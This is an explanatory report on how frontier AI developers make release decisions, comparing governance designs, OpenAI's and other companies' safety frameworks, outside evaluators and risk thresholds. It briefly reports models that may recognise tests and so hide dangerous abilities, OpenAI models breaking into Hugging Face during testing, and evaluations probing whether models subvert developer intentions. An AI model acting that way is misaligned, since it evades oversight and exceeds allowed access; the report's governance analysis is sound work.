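# How frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model, and what a written protocol should say

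## What a release decision is and what a written protocol for it covers

In a release decision, the developer of an AI model decides whether to make it available to people outside the company, to whom, and on what terms. The models discussed here are foundation models, which are large systems that learn from broad data and can do many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. "Frontier" models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. A release protocol is the developer's written procedure for making the release decision.

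The abilities that make these models useful can also make them dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems that write working code also help people write malware. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Most of this risk management remains voluntary, so a great deal depends on the procedure each developer sets for itself.

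### From training to release

A developer first collects data and trains a model on it. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, so that it makes fewer mistakes. The developer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and feedback, which shapes how it responds to requests. Testers measure what it can do (capability evaluations) and attack it to provoke failures (red-teaming). Staff begin to use it for practical work (internal deployment). Selected outsiders may get access next, followed by paying customers or the public.

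The developer can say no at several points on this path. Before training, it can decline to build the model or can filter hazardous material out of the data. After testing, it can send the model back for more work, or withhold it from staff, from the first outsiders, or from general release. After release, it can still restrict access or withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights for download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

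Internal deployment gets the least outside attention of these points. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the most advanced systems are often used internally first. Outsiders know far less about how developers decide on this step than about how they decide on external release, and some researchers cited in the survey suspect that many companies have no real internal rules for it.

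A decision to release a model also rests on limited evidence, because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the management of risks from AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It adds that the risks are not confined to these stages. A protocol that ends at release therefore leaves out the period when much of the evidence becomes available.

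### The basic terms

- *Release*: making a model available to anyone outside the developer, through a product, an interface for programmers (an API) or a download.
- *General release*: release to the public or to all paying customers, without individual vetting.
- *Partial release*: release to some users only, or with some capabilities withheld.
- *Conditional release*: release that the developer allows only while stated safeguards or terms hold.
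- *Staged release*: release in planned steps, each of which depends on what the last one showed.
- *Safeguard*: a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or checking who uses it.
- *Residual risk*: the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.
- *Safety framework*: a developer's company-wide policy on severe risks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.
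- *System card*: the report a developer publishes on one model's tests, risks and safeguards; some developers call it a model card.

A release can be partial, conditional and staged at the same time. For example, a developer might give a medical model to fifty hospitals, on condition that they log every use, and add more hospitals if three months pass without an incident.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A framework may contain a release protocol, but it can also list dangerous capabilities and promised safeguards without stating who approves a launch. A system card can likewise report test results in detail and leave out how anyone weighed them.

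### What the 2023 index asked for

In October 2023, a group at Stanford, MIT and Princeton used 100 yes-or-no indicators to score ten developers on how much they told the public about their main models (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). Indicator 66, "Release decision-making", reads: "Is the developer's protocol for deciding whether or not to release a model disclosed?"

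According to the indicator's notes, release "falls along a spectrum, with many forms of partial release", and developers may think about release differently. Under these notes, a developer earns the point for "any clear protocol that discusses the decision-making process", even if the protocol is general to the developer and not specific to the model under review.

This is a low bar, because the indicator sets no standard for the protocol's content. The index's general rules required a developer to state the information explicitly or point to the document that contains it, so a vague statement would not count. But a clear statement that the chief executive decides alone, on whatever evidence she chooses, would seem to qualify. Developers also generally earned a point for openly saying that they did not do the thing in question, so announcing "we have no release protocol" might have earned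 one too.

The notes acknowledge a spectrum of partial release but don't require the protocol to cover it. A developer could meet the wording by explaining only how it chooses between release and no release. Accepting a company-wide protocol is reasonable, since a developer would have little reason to write a new procedure for every model. But the point then doesn't show whether anyone applied the procedure to the model being scored. The next indicator, "Release process", covers how the developer released the model, such as who got access at which stage, but a discussion of the developer's releases in general also meets it.

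Governments asked for even less. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compared the 100 indicators with six government policies as they stood in February 2024, including the EU AI Act and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. They found no requirement in any of the six that matched either indicator. One person read each policy conservatively, so a less strict reader might have found partial matches. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) have since revised the indicators substantially in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

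### The wider definition of 2026

Ziosi and colleagues use a broader definition, in which deployment decision protocols determine "whether, how, and under what conditions" a developer releases an AI system or makes it available for use. This includes partial, staged and conditional releases, while the 2023 wording covered only "whether" to release. Ziosi and colleagues also discuss internal deployment under the same heading.

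A release decision can be described as a loop, an approach that draws on established risk management standards. The developer estimates the risk, adds safeguards, and then estimates the risk that remains, called the residual risk. If that is still unacceptable, the developer can add more safeguards and estimate again, halt deployment, or recall models already on the market.

The standards also require an organisation to record the results of its risk assessment, communicate them and review them at the appropriate level. In safety-critical industries, the justification often has to show that nobody could reasonably have reduced the risk further. It can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues treat the value of safety cases for frontier AI as an open question. Engineers developed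 them for mature technologies whose hazards they could list, and a safety case cannot rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of. A protocol can reasonably require a safety case, but a finished one should not settle the decision by itself.

### The questions a protocol must answer

The 2023 indicator and the 2026 definition together imply a fairly definite list of questions.

1. Who decides? A procedure for deciding needs a person or body that can say yes or no.
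2. Who advises? Review at the appropriate level requires someone other than the team that wants to launch.
3. On what evidence? The loop runs on risk estimates, so the protocol has to name the tests and the version of the model they cover.
4. By what criterion? "Acceptable" means nothing until someone writes down what the developer will accept.
5. Among which options? These include the partial, conditional and staged forms, as well as halting.
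6. How do they record the decision? The reasons have to exist on paper before anyone can review them.
7. Who may reverse it? Recall is one of the listed responses, and somebody needs the authority to order it.

Parts of this list are older than today's frontier models. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), which looked at how other fields handle hazardous research, called for a set of release options, a rubric for choosing among them, a process for applying the rubric to each case, and clarity about who decides and who gets access. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) asked researchers to plan how users could report problems or appeal, and how those reports would lead to changes in the model. Such reports matter for reversing a release, because a person with the power to withdraw a model can use it only if they learn of problems.

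An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a company called Alder has built Alder-3, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Its safeguards are meant to stop strangers from using it to break into systems. Outside testers tried 300 times to get past them and succeeded 6 times. The launch is ten days away.

| Question | A vague protocol | A specific protocol |
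|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | "Senior leadership" | The chief executive and the head of safety; both must sign |
| Who advises? | "Relevant experts" | The security team and two outside reviewers, in writing, five working days ahead |
| On what evidence? | "Rigorous testing" | Tests of the final version with safeguards on, including at least 300 attacks by outsiders |
| By what criterion? | "Benefits outweigh risks" | For general release, fewer than 1 attack in 100 succeeds |
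| Among which options? | "Release when ready" | General release; release to vetted security firms; more safeguards and a new test; no release |
| How do they record it? | "We document our decisions" | A signed memo with reasons and any dissent, filed before launch |
| Who may reverse it? | "We act as needed" | The head of safety alone can suspend access; restoring it takes both signatures |

Alder's leaders would comply with the vague protocol whether they launched on schedule or postponed for a year. The specific protocol rules out general release, because 6 successes in 300 is 2 in 100, which is over the limit. The leaders can still choose any of the other three options, but the memo must give their reasons.

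The specific protocol could still be a bad one, because its limit may be far too loose. At a success rate of 1 in 100, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and someone with automated tools can make 300 attempts in an afternoon. But a critic can calculate this only because Alder wrote down a number, and she couldn't do so if the protocol said only that "benefits outweigh risks".

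### Having, publishing and following a protocol

Having a protocol, publishing it and following it are separate facts, and each needs its own evidence. Alder might write the specific protocol and follow it faithfully for years without publishing it. It might publish the protocol and then launch Alder-3 without one of the required signatures. It might also publish a description of a procedure that nobody inside the company has used.

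For the 2023 index, Bommasani and colleagues used only what developers had made public by 15 September 2023, so a missing point does not show that a developer lacked a protocol. Companies do hold back information that they could disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the next edition, asked developers to report on each indicator directly, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

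The hardest of these facts for an outsider to establish is whether a developer followed its protocol. Dozens of social media platforms have published regular transparency reports on content removal and government requests, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the companies rarely give third parties enough access to check the figures. A decision memo that a developer publishes about its own launch is also hard for outsiders to check. To find out whether Alder kept to its rules, an outsider would need the signed memo and its date, the test results behind it, and the date the first customer got access.

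## Who decides, in governance proposals and in developers' own documents

At Alder, the invented company in the example above, the chief executive and the head of safety both had to sign before a launch. Real developers divide the decision in other ways. The division matters because the people who know a model best usually also gain from launching it.

### Why the people who gain should not judge alone

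An estimate of residual risk always involves some judgement. Alder's testers can report that 6 attacks in 300 succeeded, but somebody has to guess how many attackers will try and how much damage one could do, then decide whether that risk is tolerable. An executive who makes these judgements alone has a reason to lean towards launching, because her company collects the revenue while strangers bear most of the harm if she is wrong. Tests before release predict harm poorly, so the evidence can often be read as reassuring, and even an honest executive who wants to launch will find that reading easier to believe.

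Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that commercial pressure may lead companies to cut corners on safety. Their example is Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. California's attorney general has since made a similar accusation in a lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The general concern about commercial pressure is reasonable whether or not a court accepts that allegation.

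The worry justifies a second judge who has no stake in the launch, but it doesn't settle whether that judge should make the final decision. People without a stake also tend to have less access to the evidence. Schuett and colleagues find this trade-off between independence and access in the choice between an internal and an external board. Employees get information easily and understand how the company works, but senior management can disband their committee at any time. Outsiders can speak more freely but need longer to learn what is going on.

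### Four ways to divide the decision

The simplest design leaves the decision with an executive and requires her to hear advice first. One person is accountable for the outcome, and the company can move quickly. But she decides how much weight to give the advice, and if she also picks the advisers, she can avoid unwelcome advice by choosing people likely to agree with her.

If a committee holds a veto, the executive can still decline to launch a model but cannot launch one alone. Schuett and colleagues compare such a committee to an institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects at universities. This kind of ethics board could review a model's risks itself, check someone else's review, or commission an outside one. Depending on its powers, it could veto or delay a deployment.

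A company can also give its board of directors the right to reverse the executive's decision. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, which makes them more powerful than any committee of staff, but many of them work part-time and depend on management for information. They also can't recall a model once the company has published its weights, so the right to reverse is much more useful if the board hears about a launch before it happens.

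In the fourth design, an outside evaluator examines the model and its safeguards from inside the company and reports on them. The evaluator normally has no vote, so its influence depends on what it can see and what it can publish.

A company can combine these designs. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for one such combination, based on corporate risk management, in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the research and product teams, who build the systems and are responsible for the risks. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two do their work, and they report to the board of directors. The model is useful for finding gaps, such as when only the team that designed the safeguards checks them. It doesn't specify who signs the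 release, so a protocol still has to name that person.

### Binding and advisory powers

An adviser's view is binding if the company must follow it or face a penalty. According to Schuett and colleagues, this is hard to arrange for a body inside the company, because employees cannot easily enforce a decision against their employer. An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding on the company. The board still cannot physically stop a launch, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. The contract could also let the company's directors override the external board, for instance by the same voting majority that the board reached.

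When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the only ethics board with binding powers they knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. It rules on individual posts after the fact, which is a much smaller concession for a company than letting outsiders hold up its main product. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist a binding board because they would not want to give outsiders that power.

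Advisory bodies have some leverage because they can publish their views and their members can resign. At Axon, a company that sells tasers and police equipment, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations attracted attention but effectively ended the board's work. Because an adviser can resign only once, the threat of resignation is a poor way to influence a company that releases several models a year.

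Voting rules can matter as much as formal powers. Schuett and colleagues note that a high majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction stops a release depends on the default. Suppose a committee of ten needs seven votes to act. Four members can stop a launch by withholding their votes if the committee must vote to approve it, but the same four can let it go ahead if the committee must vote to block it. The most important thing for a protocol to specify about a committee's vote is therefore what happens to the launch if the vote falls short.

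The rules for appointing and removing board members matter for the same reason. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company be unable to remove members for the substance of their decisions, and that the board choose its own later members.

### The case against committees

Critics of shared decisions reasonably worry that if an executive and a committee both approve a bad launch, each can blame the other. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams that rely on an ethics board may assess risks less thoroughly themselves, which is especially bad if the board can do only quick checks. They think clear expectations and incentives could reduce this effect. It would also help to make the committee accountable only for deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the executive accountable for everything else.

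Boards can also cause delays. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and Meta's Oversight Board gives at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings, though only two days' notice of remote ones outside emergencies. A developer that updates its models every few weeks cannot wait for a body like that. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests a small permanent "deployment committee" and the right to call meetings at short notice. Decisions could then be made as quickly as staffing allows, but the full board would see few of them.

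Expertise is the hardest problem of the three. Reviewing a company's risk management takes specialized knowledge that most ethics board members will not have. Few people are qualified, and they are seldom free to work full-time. Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee has invited engineers to its working groups, which helps with technical questions. But engineers who explain the evidence to the committee also shape how it understands that evidence, and they may work on the product under review.

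Nobody has measured how much any of these bodies reduces risk. Schuett and colleagues say it is unclear how much an ethics board would add if a company already assesses its models extensively, and they recommend one mainly as an extra layer of defence. Their case rests on reasoning and a few examples, two of which are boards that collapsed. The objections, which are no better tested, are good reasons to reject a slow, part-time committee with vague duties, but they don't show that an executive should decide alone.

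### OpenAI from December 2023 to November 2026

The published versions of OpenAI's rules show how one company's design has changed. OpenAI released the first on 18 December 2023, weeks after its board briefly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* divides assessment between two bodies. The existing Preparedness team evaluates models, forecasts risks and collects proposed safeguards from other teams. A new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, reviews that work and helps leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. The Straits Times reported that the team would send the group a monthly report, and the group would send recommendations to chief executive Sam Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team would decide whether to release a model, and the board could reverse their decision.

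The arrangement's best feature was that the directors received the advice directly, so they did not depend on the executives' account of it. But the way advisers were chosen was its main weakness. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can override them. Members who want another term therefore have a reason to agree with the chief executive.

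The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and describes the path to a decision in much more detail:

1. Staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework demands stronger safeguards. It can also ask for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts.
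3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and the limits of the information.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

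The group approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might happen, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. But it only advises on the most important question, whether to release the model. It is also made up of insiders. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders."

Two details in OpenAI's rules encourage the group to find a way to launch. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. And when the group finds the safeguards insufficient, its listed options are to recommend other deployment conditions or better safeguards, but not to recommend against release. Another rule implies that option by requiring sufficient safeguards before a model with a "High" capability is deployed, but an adviser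 under pressure would be better off having it in writing.

An appendix on decision-making defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and the board keeps its power to reverse a decision.

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it planned to create another advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, which would bring experienced security practitioners into close collaboration with its staff (Coulton, 2025). The announcement described no role for the council in approving releases.

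#### The governance framework of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document is less specific about who decides. A model whose residual risk falls within acceptable levels "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and "may be deployed", but this wording does not identify who approves it. For more on deployment governance, OpenAI refers the reader to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

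The document does assign responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Regulators need this information, but it doesn't show which person approves a release, or whether the Irish directors could stop a launch that the leadership in San Francisco had approved.

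In an improvement on the earlier text, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If staff describe those conditions carefully, whoever can withdraw the model will know what to watch for. The document draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate".

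#### The summer of 2026

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which writes the company's risk reports, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A company can reorganise such a team without changing its written rules on who decides, and the reports may get better or worse as a result. Schuett and colleagues had listed this as a standing weakness of internal bodies.

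On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's changes to two events: OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and an upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the highest cybersecurity threshold.

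The break-in bears on who decides because it happened before any release. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Even a fully independent release committee would not have prevented the break-in if its work began only when someone proposed a launch. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this at the time.

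#### Three stages, and a review that "may" happen

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff confine the model to isolated test environments. During internal deployment, they test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and monitor it closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse at scale. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

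The three-stage scheme is a clear improvement on a single approval before launch, because someone has to approve internal deployment, the step outsiders usually know least about. The April 2025 framework covered some internal uses, such as agents that substantially advance the frontier, and the governance framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases".

The role of the Safety Advisory Group is less clear. According to the post, determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". "May" makes the group's involvement optional, or at least occasional, and "with" suggests that another team is responsible for the review and consults the group. Under the April 2025 framework, by contrast, the group itself received a report on every covered model and judged the safeguards.

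OpenAI may simply have been describing a filter in which safety staff handle routine cases and send difficult ones to the group of senior staff. A company that moves many models between stages cannot send every one to such a group. A blog post also doesn't repeal the April 2025 framework, which itself left out models with no plausible chance of crossing a new threshold.

If only some determinations go to the group, a rule should determine which ones. If the team responsible for the model chooses, the group will see the cases the team already doubts and miss those where the team is confident but wrong. The Hugging Face incident was a case of the second kind. Under the April 2025 text, the group settled any ambiguity about whether the framework covered a model, so it had the power to prevent itself from being bypassed. The wording "may be reviewed" doesn't provide that protection.

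### What other developers have written

The other companies' documents described here are editions from 2025, and several companies have revised theirs since. They are useful for comparing designs, but not for identifying who signs today.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed. They relied on written reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards, and first sought comments inside the company and sometimes outside it. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the reports and the comments with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could not veto a launch under the policy, but they had the strong, if slow, power to change who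 sat on the board. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

Version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, came closest to a committee veto. A model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels could be generally released only after an "appropriate" corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The company gave its AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body, but the company chooses both the body and its members.

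Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025), the executive officers responsible for AI governance receive a recommendation and make the final decision themselves or through delegates. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, February 2025), a leadership team can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) directs reports of a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and has senior leadership approve the safeguards before deployment. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, but owning a risk does not necessarily include the authority to refuse a launch.

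In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. They offer it as guidance for developers in general, so it is not in the table.

A dash marks a role to which the document assigns no identifiable person or body.

| Document | Who prepares the evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who is told |
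|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Preparedness team | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and leadership | Board | Board, which gets the group's recommendations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Staff, in two reports | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if it wants them | Leadership | Board | Board committee; employees on request; the public, in part |
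| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | — | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts where available | — (refers to the Preparedness Framework) | — | The public, through system cards |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Staff, in two reports | Internal and some outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | — | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, beforehand |
| Google DeepMind, version 2, February 2025 | — | — | An "appropriate" governance body | — | Governments, in some cases |
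| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Authors of the recommendation | Executive officers or delegates | — | The public, in part |
| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team | — | The public, in part |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | — | Senior leadership | — | Three named officers, if a model crosses a threshold |
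| xAI, August 2025 | — | — | Not clear | — | The public, in part |

The "who can reverse" column is empty for every developer except OpenAI. Directors at the other developers can still normally overrule or replace executives under company law, but that general power doesn't set a date by which they must be told about a launch. Anthropic's policy set such a deadline without mentioning reversal, and the deadline may be more useful than an explicit power to reverse.

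An employee who reads that "senior leadership" or "a leadership team" makes a decision can tell roughly how high it goes, but not whether one member's objection is enough to stop it. A company that wants to be more exact could start from the model framework by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), which is based on the EU's code of practice and California's law and has a separate section on the decision-making process.

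### Outside evaluators with access

In September 2026 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', after Anthropic made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for their work, including how to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

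The terms for Apollo are the most specific. As Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relates, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
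- Staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. To publish findings from conversations with staff, Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

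These terms are decent on publication but weaker on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. Transluce gets access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its arrangement with METR is narrower. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to discount its tone somewhat. Zvi welcomes the agreements and approves of the four evaluators, but he also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

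Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

None of the four evaluators decides whether a model is released. Their first assessments concern training and internal use, and the published terms give them no power to delay a launch. They resemble the third of Schuett's three lines, except that part of their report is public. They may find that a safeguard doesn't work, and a company would find it awkward to launch a model after such a finding was published, but this can't affect the launch if the report comes out afterwards.

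### Block, delegate, record

Three plain questions help to separate these designs, because the documents can look alike until something goes wrong.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a launch. It may find the safeguards insufficient, but OpenAI's leadership may reject that finding. OpenAI's framework also forbids deploying a High-capability model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If leadership overruled the group and deployed such a model, the two would disagree about whether the company had broken its own rule, and only the board could settle the matter. Google DeepMind's governance body could block a general release, at least on paper. Anthropic's 2025 policy named two deciders, one of them the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had something close to a veto if both had to agree.

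OpenAI's chief executive can designate another person to decide, and Microsoft's executive officers can use delegates. Some delegation is sensible, since a chief executive has no reason to study every minor update. But neither company's wording prevents the delegate from being the executive in charge of the product, who has a direct interest in launching it. Anthropic's policy avoided part of this problem by naming a second office whose purpose was safety.

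OpenAI undertakes to document the reports that its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. It also undertakes to publish its own reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. Neither commitment requires leadership to state that it overruled the group. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, internal comments went to the board and the trust along with the decision, so an objection could reach people other than those it criticised.

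OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. If they compare that summary with what the company launched and find that the recommendation was overruled, they can report it under the company's policy for raising concerns.

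## How risk thresholds enter the decision, in theory and in published frameworks

Whoever signs a release needs something to compare the evidence with, such as a threshold, which is a limit the developer fixes in advance. Alder's protocol allowed general release only if fewer than 1 attack in 100 got past the safeguards. That threshold applies to safeguards, but most published thresholds apply to the model itself, and the consequences of crossing one vary a lot.

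### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity.

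Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a very rough guide to danger. The authors would use it as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny and early precautions such as better security, and never as the test for release. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can already test for them, so a capability threshold can trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. Risk is what ultimately matters, but estimates of it are still too unreliable to settle a decision.

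The labels developers give their thresholds can be misleading. OpenAI's first framework called its limits "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do. OpenAI's two current frameworks also differ in that the Frontier Governance Framework uses legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

Other industries have used true risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries use two limits like these and require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they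 are worth.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting risk thresholds for AI. A company that sets its limit beforehand cannot see a high risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Common units, such as expected deaths, also let developers compare different dangers. Without them, a developer might unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. And a regulator could set a limit without prescribing particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

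They also list serious objections. AI has so many uses that nobody can map every path to harm. Someone has to decide how to weigh benefits against deaths, how much safety is worth its cost, and what to do when these estimates are uncertain. Regulators have a better claim to make those choices than companies do. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate instead of loosening the limit.

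Their answer is to use risk thresholds mostly at one remove:

1. The developer decides how much risk it will accept.
2. Its staff build risk models, which trace how a capability could lead to harm. They can start with a few important scenarios.
3. They use these models to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level helps to set the capability threshold.

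Before a release, staff test the model mainly for dangerous capabilities. They can also estimate the risk directly, but the estimate is one consideration among several. In 2024 most developers seemed to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but pay little attention to how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society's defences may hold.

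Later work has mostly refined this position. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a threshold should be worded specifically enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, but warns that numbers are useful only if they are connected to decisions.

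Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put more weight on stating the risk limit openly. A developer that doesn't state a limit still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. Stelling and colleagues would pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, and justify the pair by showing that it keeps the remaining risk under the stated limit. Alder's 1 in 100 could be the safeguard standard in such a pair, but it lacks a measurable sign of danger to go with it and the justification. All twelve developers in their study scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk limit.

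### A worked calculation

Every figure in this example is invented. A developer worries about attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. It believes that 50 people a year attempt one and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. With unrestricted help from its new model, each would have a 0.3 per cent chance. The model therefore adds

50 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.1 expected attacks a year,

or one every ten years. The developer has set a limit of 0.01, which is one extra attack in a century.

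| Share of attackers the safeguards stop | Added attacks a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | Within the limit |
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 | Exactly at the limit |
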